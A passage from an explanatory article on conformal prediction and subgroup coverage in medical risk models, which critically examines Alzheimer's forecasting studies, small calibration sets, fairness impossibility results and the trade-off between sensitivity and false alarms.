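Pooling all patients avoids the problem of small groups, but one width may not suit everyone. Suppose a cohort has 900 ordinary patients and 100 high-risk patients, and a band of plus or minus 4 points contains the outcomes of 830 ordinary patients (92%) and 70 high-risk patients (70%). Overall coverage is 90%, so a method that targets 90% would produce a band of about that width. With a million patients in the same proportions, the width would be estimated more precisely, but the band would still miss the outcomes of about 30% of the high-risk group.

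*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* calls this mechanism tail-heaviness, because extreme errors are more common in the group than in the population. If the high-risk patients need a width of 7 for 90% coverage, their shortfall of 20 percentage points is the share of their errors between 4 and 7. This share doesn't depend on the size of the calibration set, so only a wider band for the group removes the shortfall.

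Separate calibration provides that wider band, but it also makes the calibration set smaller. Raising the coverage level from 90% to 95% worsens the size problem, because the minimum group size rises from 9 to 19, but it helps the pooled band, which widens and leaves less of the heavy tail outside.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* therefore calibrates by group but reuses data. It splits the patients into ten parts and trains several models, so that almost every patient can help calibrate a model that was not trained on them. If a group's own margin is narrower than the pooled margin, the group gets the pooled one. The proven guarantee is weaker when data are reused this way. For a nominal 90% band, the guaranteed coverage is slightly less than 80%, and it applies to the population as a whole.

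### The luck of one calibration set

Even in a group with enough calibration patients, coverage varies from one calibration set to another. To see by how much, replace each calibration error by its percentile among the errors of all possible patients. For n random patients, these percentiles are n random numbers between 0 and 1 (assuming no ties). The band's true coverage is the k-th smallest of them, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution with

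mean = k/(n + 1), variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, k is 18. Coverage then has a mean of 90% and a variance of 36/8,400, so its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points. For the set of about 29 homozygotes in Tassopoulou and colleagues' calibration data, the standard deviation is 5.4 points, and about one in six sets of that size would give coverage below 85%.

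Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, consider the case of ten calibration examples. The largest of the ten errors then sets the margin, so coverage is below 80% only if all ten fall below the 80th percentile of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* to the common claim that conformal guarantees hold however small the calibration set is. The claim is true of coverage averaged over many calibration sets, but a hospital would have to recalibrate repeatedly with fresh patients to benefit from that average. In practice, it calibrates once and then uses the model on many patients. They demonstrated the problem with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine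 types. Among calibration sets of ten images, 19% gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. With 200 images, the problem disappeared.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how a hospital can be, say, 95% confident that the model it uses has at least 90% coverage, which is a stronger guarantee than 90% coverage on average. His simpler formula requires about 150 calibration patients, but the exact one works with 29. If the largest of 29 errors sets the margin, coverage is below 90% only when all 29 errors fall below the 90th percentile of the error distribution, which has a probability of 4.7%. The 29 homozygotes would be just enough, but the worst-predicted of them would then set the width of the band for every homozygote. This supports the view of Kladny and colleagues that such guarantees become useful only with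 very large calibration sets.

### Why no method can promise coverage to every individual

Ideally, each patient would have 90% coverage given everything the clinic knows about them:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every profile x.

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every exact patient profile without further assumptions about the data. Suppose a method gives a finite band to a patient whose exact profile nobody else shares, which is normal when a model uses dozens of variables. A second population could differ only in that patients almost exactly like this one have wildly scattered outcomes. If such patients are rare enough, the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. The data then look the same in both populations, so the method gives the same band, which usually misses the patient's outcome in the second population.

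A method that works in every population must therefore give such patients infinitely wide bands at least 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction set must include each label at least 90% of the time, so most sets contain both. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for the average outcome of patients with a given profile, which is the patient's true risk when the outcome is yes or no. Without further assumptions, then, no method can guarantee a margin around one person's risk either.

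If we assume that outcomes change smoothly with patients' characteristics, data from similar patients are informative about each patient, and coverage can approach 90% for each profile as the data grow. The problem also disappears when many patients share a profile exactly. For example, a model that uses only sex and the number of APOE4 copies has six profiles, and a clinic could calibrate each one separately.

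Barber and colleagues examined the weaker goal of covering every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has thought of. The α/p rule offers a crude solution. A 99.5% band for everyone guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. For 90% coverage of groups as small as the APOE4 homozygotes, everyone would need a band of about 99.3%. With 396 calibration patients, the second-largest error in the whole set would determine the band's width. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this, so users have to choose which groups to protect.

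### Named groups, overlapping groups and learned groups

Separate calibration protects the groups a user has named, provided the groups do not overlap. Tassopoulou and colleagues calibrated their bands five times, once each by sex, race, diagnosis, education and APOE4 status. A Black man with two copies of APOE4 therefore has one band for men, another for Black participants and another for people with two copies, but none guarantees 90% coverage for Black men with two copies. Barber and colleagues suggest giving each patient the widest band of any group they belong to, which is safe but can make bands far wider than necessary.

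Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups more efficiently. They start from the fact that exact coverage for every individual is equivalent to

E[f(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the band contains the outcome and 0 if it does not, and f assigns a weight to each patient. No practical method can meet this condition for every possible f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for functions the user selects. If f is 1 for everyone, the condition is ordinary population-level coverage. If f is 1 for homozygotes and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage for homozygotes. A user can include both, along with functions for sex and race, and the method adjusts the margins until all the conditions hold together. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*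 (2026) describes this relaxation as a partial way around the impossibility result.

The weights can also represent a different mix of patients. If the ratio of homozygotes to other patients is three times as high in a memory clinic as in the calibration data, weighting homozygotes by 3 and everyone else by 1 reproduces the clinic's mix. The guarantee then extends to that clinic, as long as patients with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. It wouldn't extend to a clinic whose scanner measures the hippocampus differently.

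Small groups are still expensive. With G groups, the coverage of a group with population share p is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + G / ((n + 1)p).

Tassopoulou and colleagues divided patients in five ways, giving 13 groups in total. With 396 calibration patients, the upper limit on coverage for homozygotes would be above 100%, so the guarantee would not rule out bands that are much too wide. With 4,000 patients, the limit would be about 94%. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version with exactly 90% coverage in every group, but it adds randomness to the bands.

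*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of named groups. The network learns a few recurring patterns of error and describes each patient as a mixture of them, say 70% one pattern and 30% another. The method converts each calibration error into a percentile of the errors expected for that patient, then runs the usual procedure on the percentiles. If the network learned the patterns perfectly, every group would have 90% coverage.

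In practice the patterns are approximate, and the guarantee holds only for the population as a whole. A group's coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the largest difference between the group's distribution of percentiles and the population's. A clinic needs outcomes from the group to estimate Δ, so the formula provides little assurance for a group with few patients.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with patients grouped by race, sex and insurance. Group coverage differed from 90% by an average of 27.1 percentage points with population-level label sets and 0.8 points with the learned patterns. With FaReG, a rival method that searches for poorly covered groups, the average difference was 0.5 points, but the sets were slightly larger.

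The figure of 27.1 is surprisingly high, given that the population-level sets had 91% coverage overall. By the reasoning behind the α/p rule, two groups could average such a gap only if one made up less than a fifth of the patients and more than half of its outcomes fell outside their sets. That can't be true of men and women if their numbers are similar. The overall coverage of the population-level sets also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, compared with 0.07 for the new method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing an unstable baseline.

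### Coverage is not sensitivity

A method that outputs label sets can have high coverage without detecting any cases of a disease. If 10% of patients will develop the disease, a method that gives everyone the set "healthy" has 90% coverage and zero sensitivity. This is the α/p rule applied to the true cases. Ding and colleagues imagine a system for head scans whose sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time but list only common, fairly harmless conditions, so it misses every brain haemorrhage.

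Bands around a measurement are more closely connected to detection. Suppose a clinic flags every patient whose band includes hippocampal shrinkage above some danger rate. It can miss a patient whose hippocampus will shrink faster than that only if the band fails to contain the true rate, which happens for at most 10% of all patients. But if 20% of patients have such fast shrinkage, the clinic could still miss up to 50% of them (0.1/0.2). Patients who develop dementia without fast shrinkage can go unflagged even if every band contains the true rate.

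A clinic can limit missed detections directly by calibrating its threshold only on true cases. Suppose it has records of 19 patients who later developed dementia, and the model's two lowest scores for them were 4% and 7%. For a missed-detection rate of at most α = 10%, the clinic computes j = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋, where m is the number of cases and the brackets mean "round down", and uses the j-th lowest score as its threshold. Here j is 2, so it flags everyone who scores at least 7%. A future case is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked by score with the other 19, and the clinic misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest, which has a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%.

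Vovk calls the general form of this method label-conditional, because it calibrates each outcome separately. He tested it on 4,601 emails, with a target error rate of 5%. Ordinary conformal sets left out the true label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam, on average over eight runs. Label-conditional sets brought both rates to just over 5%.

The guarantee limits missed detections but not false alarms. If the model gives some true cases very low scores, the threshold drops until the clinic flags almost everyone. Vovk also proved that label-conditional sets built from a model's scores offer nearly the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as ordinary thresholds. With 200 cases and 400 non-cases for calibration, the difference is at most about half a percentage point. The method therefore gives the clinic a principled way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't make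 the model better at distinguishing cases from non-cases.

The permitted misses can also fall mostly on one group. If a group accounts for a share r of all true cases, its missed-detection rate can be as high as α/r. In the ADNI audit by Yuan and colleagues, 10 of the more than 300 people who progressed were Hispanic, so a threshold that caught 90% of all progressors could have missed all 10. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a reason to expect misses to be somewhat concentrated. When a group's outcomes are harder to predict, its scores tend to be less extreme, so fewer of its members rank among the highest-risk patients.

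A clinic could calibrate a separate threshold on each group's true cases, but each group has fewer cases than patients. With 10 Hispanic progressors, j is 1, so the lowest score among them becomes the threshold for the whole group. With the 7 Black progressors in the same audit, j is 0, and the clinic could guarantee a 10% limit only by flagging every Black patient.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

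More data would solve the problem of small groups, but it would not resolve a conflict that arises when a disease is more common in one group than another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) examined this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, after a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that the tool made different kinds of error for Black and white defendants, and its defenders replied that a given score meant the same risk for both.

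Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect model can't meet three conditions at once unless the groups have the same disease frequency. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score among people with the disease is the same in every group, and that the average among people without it is too.

The core of the proof is short. Let b be a group's disease frequency, u the average score of its true cases and v the average score of its non-cases. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals b, so

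b = bu + (1 − b)v, and therefore b/(1 − b) = v/(1 − u).

If two groups have the same u and v, the right-hand side is the same for both, so b must be the same too. The exception is a perfect model, which gives every case a score of 1 and every non-case a score of 0.

The invented clinic from the section on audits shows the effect. Every score there was correct, and 20% of group A and 14% of group B had the disease. Patients with the disease had an average score of 25% in group A and 18.6% in group B, while patients without it averaged 18.8% and 13.3%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or the disease frequencies are nearly equal.

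Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. For a group with disease frequency b, the share of healthy people whom a model falsely flags is

b/(1 − b) × sensitivity × (1 − precision)/precision.

If a model has the same sensitivity and precision in two groups but the disease is more common in one, its false-alarm rates must differ. In the chest X-rays, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart. A model with 80% sensitivity and 50% precision in both groups would falsely flag 17.9% of the healthy Black patients and 10.4% of the healthy white patients.

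Differences in disease frequency between groups don't excuse scoring high-risk patients too low, because a model can be calibrated in every group despite them. But a clinic using such a model still has to choose between applying one risk threshold to everyone and missing the same proportion of cases in every group. If it chooses equal miss rates, a patient with a 12% risk may get a scan in one group but not in another.

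## Coverage tests in Alzheimer's cohorts

Two studies of Alzheimer's research data measured how often conformal bands contain the outcomes of high-risk groups. Both found that a population-level band can reach its stated coverage overall and still fall short for some of these groups. Calibrating each group separately worked in one study but often failed in the other, which had far fewer calibration patients.

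### Forecasts of brain volume

Tassopoulou and colleagues forecast the volumes of the hippocampus and the ventricles for their 2,200 participants. The ventricles are fluid-filled spaces in the brain that grow as Alzheimer's disease advances. Each model used only information from a person's first visit, including age, sex, diagnosis, APOE4 status and the volumes of 145 brain regions.

The participants came for scans at irregular times, which rules out methods that need everyone to follow one schedule. When the researchers looked for people with scans at months 3, 7, 9 and 12, they found 37. They therefore gave each calibration patient a single score, however many scans the patient had:

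R = max over visits t of |Yₜ − Ŷₜ| / σₜ

Yₜ is the measured volume, Ŷₜ is the forecast and σₜ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty at that time. Suppose a patient has three scans, the forecasts are wrong by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 units, and σₜ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The scaled errors are 1, 1.5 and 2, so the patient's score is the largest of these, 2. Split conformal prediction picks one of the calibration patients' scores as the multiplier for σₜ. A new patient's measured volumes stay inside the band at every visit exactly when that patient's score is no larger than the multiplier.

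This guarantee averages over visit schedules as well as over patients. Someone with eight scans has more chances to leave the band than someone with two. If each scan independently had a 97% chance of falling inside, the band would contain every scan for 94% of people with two scans but only 78% of people with eight. A group that researchers scan more often can therefore have lower coverage, even if the model forecasts each scan equally well.

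Tassopoulou and colleagues tested five models on ten random splits of the data. In each split, a tenth of the participants formed the test set and a fifth of the rest formed the calibration set. Before calibration, two models had wider margins than 90% coverage required. The other three, including the network that gave the missed progressor a low-risk label, had margins too narrow for 90% coverage. Conformal calibration brought all five models to about 90% coverage.

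The researchers then compared groups, using one of the two cautious models. For hippocampal volume, coverage of the population-level bands fell below 90% in most groups, including people with MCI, APOE4 homozygotes and Asian participants. Bands calibrated separately for each group averaged 90% coverage in every group. For ventricular volume, the population-level bands reached 90% coverage for women, Black participants, people with less education and people without APOE4, and also for Asian participants, whose coverage had fallen short for hippocampal volume.

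In an appendix, the researchers write that the population-level hippocampal bands fell short of 90% coverage in every group. This can't happen if the bands cover 90% of people overall. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove what they call a conservation law in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*. When every group has the same margin, the shortfalls and surpluses in coverage cancel out when weighted by group size. Men made up 52.9% of the cohort, so if the bands covered 90% of people overall but only 88% of men, they must have covered about 92% of women. Overall coverage may have been slightly below 90% in these tests, or "every group" may be an exaggeration.

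The appendix has two similar problems. The researchers write that separate calibration widened the bands for every group. But the pooled margin should lie between the margins for men and women, apart from rounding, so separate calibration should widen the bands for one sex and narrow them for the other. The researchers also list homozygotes among the groups that fell short of 95% coverage, then call them the only group that reached it.

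The main finding is still plausible, because a single margin will be too narrow for any group whose forecast errors are larger than average. The size of the shortfalls is less certain because each test set had only about 16 homozygotes and 9 Asian participants. One more Asian participant outside the band would lower that group's coverage in that split by 11 percentage points.

### Finite bands for very small groups

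Calibrating a group separately at 90% coverage takes at least nine patients, so every group in this cohort was large enough. Tassopoulou and colleagues also report separately calibrated bands at 95% and 99%, which need at least 19 and 99 patients. The table estimates how many calibration patients five groups had, based on each group's share of the cohort. The last column gives the average coverage if the largest error in the group sets the band.

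| Group | Calibration patients | Enough for 95%? | Enough for 99%? | Coverage using the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian participants | 16 | no | no | 94.1% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 29 | yes | no | 96.7% |
| Black participants | 34 | yes | no | 97.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 63 | yes | no | 98.4% |
| MCI | 138 | yes | yes | 99.3% |

The researchers' own theorem gives an infinitely wide band wherever the table has a "no", but they report finite widths without explaining them. Their software may have used the largest available error when the required one did not exist. In that case, the 95% and 99% bands for Asian participants would have been identical, with an average coverage of 94%, and nobody would have noticed the shortfall from 95%. Whatever the software did, a finite 99% band for any of the first four groups is not guaranteed 99% coverage. A cohort with the same proportions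 would need about 7,500 people to provide 99 homozygotes for calibration, and about 14,000 to provide 99 Asian participants.

Averaging over ten splits also hides how much coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. With 16 calibration patients, the largest error sets even the 90% band, and about 19% of such bands (0.9¹⁶) would cover fewer than 90% of new Asian patients. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers may have little data on a particular part of the aircraft. They propose a guarantee that applies to the one band a user builds, instead of to the average over all the bands the user might have built.

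### An audit of nine attributes

The other study, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested bands on 400 people from ADNI and 658 from OASIS-3. Its models used one baseline visit to forecast each person's results 12, 24 and 48 months later. The ADNI forecasts covered 26 markers. Ten measured amyloid and ten tau, two proteins that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Four measured damage to brain tissue and two cognition. The OASIS-3 forecasts covered seven markers.

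The auditors counted a visit as covered only if every marker fell inside its band. They used two forecasting models. One, a latent ODE, represents the disease as a hidden state that changes continuously, and in this study it assumed a fixed amount of measurement noise. The other, a normalizing flow, learns how probable each combination of marker values is.

For each attribute, the auditors chose the group at highest risk before they looked at coverage. For sex, they had no reason to expect either group to do worse, so they chose men by convention. They tested nine attributes in ADNI and eight in OASIS-3, each with two models and two coverage levels, for a total of 68 combinations.

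Population-level bands fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9) in the clinical-risk groups, which the auditors defined by APOE4, diagnosis and severity of impairment. In the demographic groups, the average shortfall was 0.0 points (−1.9 to 1.7). The table gives some of the results for the normalizing flow. The repaired bands use the auditors' own method.

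| Group | Target | Population-level band | Separate calibration | Repaired band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOE4 carriers, ADNI | 90% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| | 95% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| APOE4 homozygotes, ADNI | 90% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| | 95% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| CDR-SB above 4, ADNI | 90% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| | 95% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| APOE4 homozygotes, OASIS-3 | 90% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
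| | 95% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 93.3% |

### How much of the shortfall is chance

The ADNI homozygotes had only 45 test visits, and the population-level 90% band covered 39 of them. A band with a true coverage of 90% would cover 40 or 41 on average, and would cover 39 or fewer about 29% of the time. Adding the OASIS-3 homozygotes brings the total to 116 covered visits out of 134. A band with 90% coverage would by chance cover that few or fewer roughly one time in eight, and repeated visits by the same person make such a shortfall even more likely. These data are therefore weak evidence that population-level bands fail homozygotes.

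The auditors' criterion makes chance failures common. They count a group as under-covered if its coverage is more than one percentage point below the target, but in a group with 45 visits, each visit changes coverage by 2.2 points. If true coverage were exactly 90%, such a group would fail 47% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for people with severe impairment. The population-level band covered 33 of the 40 ADNI visits by people with a CDR-SB above 4, which chance alone would produce about 10% of the time. But each of those bands used only about 73 calibration patients. When the auditors combined errors from most of the cohort to set a single, more precise margin for everyone, coverage fell to 30 of 40 visits (75%). If the true coverage were 90% and the visits were independent, a result this low would occur about one time in 200. We would expect the problem to become clearer with more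 data if extreme errors are more common in this group.

The auditors also report a correlation of −0.83 between a group's coverage and how far its own margin exceeds the population's. The correlation adds less support than it seems to, because a margin shared by all groups necessarily covers a smaller share of any group that needs a wider one.

The average of 6.1 points depends heavily on the latent ODE. The normalizing flow's published clinical-risk shortfalls average about 2 points, so the latent ODE's must average about 10. The latent ODE's fixed noise level may be part of the reason, since a model that assumes equal noise for everyone can't widen its margin for patients who are harder to predict. Readers can't check the latent ODE results because the auditors haven't posted the supplement that contains them. The confidence interval also assumes that the nine clinical-risk comparisons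 are independent, although they share many patients. For example, every homozygote is also a carrier, and people with a high CDR-SB often have a low MMSE.

Coverage varies between demographic groups, although the average shortfall across them is zero. With the normalizing flow, the 90% population-level band covered 85.4% of visits by people aged 80 or over in ADNI and 84.8% in OASIS-3. In OASIS-3, coverage was also below 90% for men (87.6%) and for people with at most 12 years of education (85.8%). Each of the three OASIS-3 shortfalls is about two standard errors, so if the visits were independent, chance would produce any one of them about one time in 50. This is stronger evidence than the audit provides for homozygotes. Surpluses in other groups, such as non-white participants in ADNI (95.1%), offset the shortfalls in the average.

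The auditors write in their abstract that population-level bands fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of the 68 combinations, which doesn't fit their other results. Elsewhere they give these bands a failure rate of 44%, which would be 15 of the 34 combinations published for the normalizing flow. Even if the bands had failed in all 34 combinations for the latent ODE, the total would be only 49. The 57 probably includes every combination in which either the population-level band or separate calibration failed. Counted that way, the normalizing flow has at least 28 failures in 34, a similar proportion to 57 in 68.

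### Why separate calibration did so badly

Separate calibration failed in 71% of high-risk groups in the audit, whereas Tassopoulou and colleagues found that it achieved 90% coverage in every group. Sample size explains part of the difference. The auditors calibrated on about 73 people at a time and set a separate margin for each follow-up date. The number of test visits suggests that the ADNI homozygotes had only about three calibration visits for each date.

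With so few visits, the band would have been infinitely wide. The auditors considered that useless at the bedside and used the largest observed error as the margin instead. The largest of three errors gives only 75% coverage on average. The homozygotes' coverage hardly changed when the target rose from 90% to 95% because the largest error set the margin both times.

The failures in groups this small therefore result from replacing infinite bands with finite ones. In ADNI, the homozygotes' bands even looked more precise than everyone else's. At the 95% target, they were only 0.7 times as wide as the auditors' reference band, a single margin for the whole population set with errors from most of the cohort. In OASIS-3, separate bands for people with a CDR-SB above 4 were a fifth of the reference width and covered 77% of visits at the 90% target.

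### The repair and its price

As a repair, the auditors calibrated each group separately, pooled calibration errors across ten folds of the cohort, and kept every group's margin at least as wide as the population-level one. Pooling raised the typical number of calibration visits for a group at one follow-up date from about 17 to about 78.

For people in ADNI with a CDR-SB above 4, separate calibration alone gave 72.5% coverage at the 95% target, and pooling raised it to 95%. Across the 17 pairs of cohort and attribute, the repair raised coverage over population-level bands by an average of 4.3 points, and by 6.7 points in the clinical-risk groups. The average gain over separate calibration was 9.5 points, but the repair had more than four times as many calibration visits per group, so this is partly a comparison of sample sizes.

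Some of the gains for individual groups are also small in absolute terms. At the 90% target, the repair raised the number of homozygote visits covered in ADNI from 39 to 41 out of 45. The repaired bands for these visits were 1.6 times the reference width.

The median repaired band was 1.2 times the reference width, compared with 1.1 times for the ordinary population-level bands. The bands widened most for the patients who are hardest to predict. For people with a CDR-SB above 4, the repaired bands were 2.1 times the reference width in ADNI at the 90% target and 2.5 times in OASIS-3 at 95%. Gao and colleagues prove that when groups differ in how large their errors are, a method can equalise their coverage or the average size of their bands, but usually not both. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* reports a similar trade-off in hospital records, where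 methods that protected finer groups often gave larger prediction sets.

Widening the band for everyone would also protect the high-risk groups, but it would make forecasts for other patients less precise. At the 95% target, the repair left bands at the reference width for people without APOE4, whereas a common band wide enough for carriers would have been 1.2 times that width.

The auditors also compared their repair with the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which can protect coverage in several overlapping groups at once. Coverage differed by only one percentage point on average. In the clinical-risk groups at the 95% target, the median width with the normalizing flow was 1.42 times the reference for the repair and 1.68 times for the Gibbs method. The largest difference in width was with the latent ODE at the 90% target, where the figures were 1.48 and 2.35. The repair also had slightly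 lower coverage there (89.8% against 91.5%), so greater efficiency doesn't explain all of that difference.

Even the narrower bands may be too wide for clinical use. Because a band must contain all 26 markers, it has to allow for the least predictable one, and the auditors acknowledge that this makes it too wide to be useful for markers the model predicts well. They suggest that a clinician choose a few markers, such as the MMSE and CDR-SB, and calibrate a band for those alone.

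### Patients the repair does not reach

Coverage was lowest for people with two risk factors. For APOE4 carriers in ADNI with a CDR-SB above 4, using a single margin for everyone gave 64% coverage at the 90% target, even with pooling. Calibrating by APOE4 status raised this to only 73%, because most carriers have milder impairment and smaller errors, which made the carriers' margin too narrow for those with severe impairment. Calibrating on both risk factors together gave 86% coverage, with bands more than twice the reference width.

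This combination had about 12 calibration patients, even after pooling. Standard conformal prediction would need at least 19 to produce a finite band at the 95% target. A band set by the largest of 12 errors has an average coverage of 12/13, or 92%, and the repaired bands achieved 91%. Recalculating from the same 12 errors can't support a 95% guarantee, so the clinic needs either more patients from this group or a lower target.

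The floor is meant to help such groups, but the evidence that it does is weak. The auditors call it necessary for combinations of risk factors, citing carriers with an MMSE below 24, whose coverage rose from 89% to 93% at the 95% target. That increase is one more covered visit, from 25 to 26 out of 28.

### Covered patients can still go unflagged

Both studies count a miss whenever a result falls outside the band, including when a patient does better than the model predicted. In the audit, a single amyloid measurement could make a visit count as a miss even if the model forecast the patient's memory scores correctly. Low coverage in a high-risk group therefore shows that the model's errors are larger than the band allows, but not that the model predicts too little decline.

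A wider band also doesn't flag anyone by itself. Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's MMSE score will be 26 in two years, with a margin of 4 points, and the true score turns out to be 20. That is below the band's lower limit of 22. If separate calibration doubles the margin to 8 points, the band extends down to 18 and includes the true score. But a clinic that refers everyone with a forecast below 24 still won't refer this patient, because the forecast is still 26.

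The wider band helps only if the clinic bases referrals on its lower end. The clinic would then refer this patient, whose worst case is 18. It would also refer a patient in the same group with a forecast of 29 and a worst case of 21, even though that patient may never decline. With the original margin of 4 points, the second patient's worst case was 25, and the clinic would not have referred them.

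## A detection test in Alzheimer's disease: missed progressors and false alarms

Two studies measured coverage, but only Tassopoulou and colleagues also flagged patients by the worst-case end of the band. They took 720 people with MCI, of whom 258 progressed to Alzheimer's dementia and 462 stayed stable, and tried to identify the progressors from forecasts of hippocampal volume. They report in their abstract that the method identifies 17.5% more high-risk patients than the usual score. The method found more progressors mostly because it flagged more people.

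### The ordinary score and the cautious score

The usual score is the predicted rate of change. If Y₀ is the volume measured at the first visit, Ŷ is the forecast for the last visit and T is the number of months between them, then

ordinary score = (Ŷ − Y₀) / T.

The new score, which the researchers call the rate-of-change bound, replaces the forecast with the lower edge of the band. That edge is Ŷ − qσ, where σ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty and q is the multiplier set by the calibration patients. So

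cautious score = (Ŷ − qσ − Y₀) / T = ordinary score − qσ/T.

Both scores are in standard deviations of hippocampal volume per month, and a more negative score means faster shrinkage. Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's hippocampus will shrink by 0.12 standard deviations over 24 months, with a margin of 0.36 either way. The ordinary score is −0.12/24, or −0.005. The cautious score adds the margin to the forecast shrinkage, which gives −0.48/24, or −0.020.

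For each score, the researchers chose the threshold that maximised Youden's index and flagged everyone at or below it. In the main comparison, the thresholds were −0.006 for the ordinary score and −0.020 for the cautious one, so only the cautious score would flag the patient in the example.

### The headline result in patients

The main result comes from a neural network called DRMC, which makes each forecast 100 times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the spread of the results as its measure of uncertainty. After conformal calibration, using the cautious score instead of the ordinary one raised sensitivity from 74.0% to 91.5% and lowered precision from 43.2% to 39.5%. The table shows the published percentages as approximate numbers of patients.

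| DRMC network | Progressors found (of 258) | False alarms (of 462) | Share of patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated, ordinary score | 173 | 224 | 55% | 43.6% |
| Uncalibrated, cautious score | 228 | 338 | 79% | 40.3% |
| Calibrated, ordinary score | 191 | 251 | 61% | 43.2% |
| Calibrated, cautious score | 236 | 362 | 83% | 39.5% |
| Flag everyone | 258 | 462 | 100% | 35.8% |

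With the calibrated network, the cautious score found 45 more progressors and raised 111 more false alarms. (The "17.5% more" is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the 191 progressors found by the ordinary score, 45 is an increase of 24%.)

A precision of 39.5% is slightly better than chance, since picking patients at random would give 35.8%, the share of progressors in the whole group. The cautious score flagged 156 more people than the ordinary score but found only 45 more progressors, or 29% of the increase, which is below the rate expected by chance.

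Random selection gives a baseline for judging whether the band did more than lengthen the list of flagged patients. The ordinary score left 278 patients unflagged, including 67 progressors. If a clinic had also flagged 156 of those 278 at random, it would have found about 38 more progressors on average. The cautious score identified 45 more. A clinic could therefore expect most of the gain from flagging 83% of its patients by almost any method. The fairer comparison would be with the ordinary score at a threshold low enough to flag 83%, but the published results don't include it.

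Tassopoulou and colleagues argue that the extra sensitivity didn't reduce overall discrimination, because the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, stayed about the same (0.546 and 0.552). But flagging all 720 patients would give an F1 of 0.528, so by this measure both results are barely better than using no model. F1 ignores the stable patients whom a model correctly doesn't flag. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The criteria are that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected value, and that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the two kinds of error by their actual consequences.

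The researchers chose their thresholds using Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the share of stable patients falsely flagged. The ordinary score does better on this measure, at about 0.20 compared with 0.13 for the cautious score.

### How much came from calibration

The cautious score uses the edge of the band, and conformal calibration sets the band's width. Using the edge accounts for nearly all of the gain in sensitivity. Switching from the forecast to the edge of DRMC's own uncalibrated margin raised sensitivity from 67.1% to 88.4%. Calibration then added about three percentage points, detecting 8 more progressors but also raising 24 more false alarms.

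Even those three points may not be due to calibration. Conformal prediction leaves the forecast unchanged, so it can't affect the ordinary score. Yet the ordinary score's sensitivity was 67.1% for the uncalibrated network and 74.0% for the calibrated one, probably because these are two different networks. The researchers trained the uncalibrated one on all the available data, but held back a fifth of it to calibrate the other. If retraining (with some randomness in the dropout) can change sensitivity by seven points, a three-point difference is weak evidence that calibration had an effect.

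The researchers ran the same test on four other models. Two of them, an ensemble of networks trained on resampled data and a network that predicts percentiles directly, had margins that were too narrow before calibration, as DRMC did. The other two combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a bell-shaped distribution around each forecast, and their margins were too wide.

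| Model | AUC uncalibrated, ordinary → cautious | AUC calibrated, ordinary → cautious | Sensitivity of cautious score, uncalibrated → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMC | 0.597 → 0.541 | 0.608 → 0.526 | 88.4% → 91.5% |
| Ensemble | 0.686 → 0.520 | 0.624 → 0.464 | 83.7% → 88.8% |
| Percentile network | 0.637 → 0.508 | 0.594 → 0.483 | 84.1% → 84.1% |
| Deep kernel Gaussian process | 0.716 → 0.435 | 0.697 → 0.438 | 92.2% → 90.3% |
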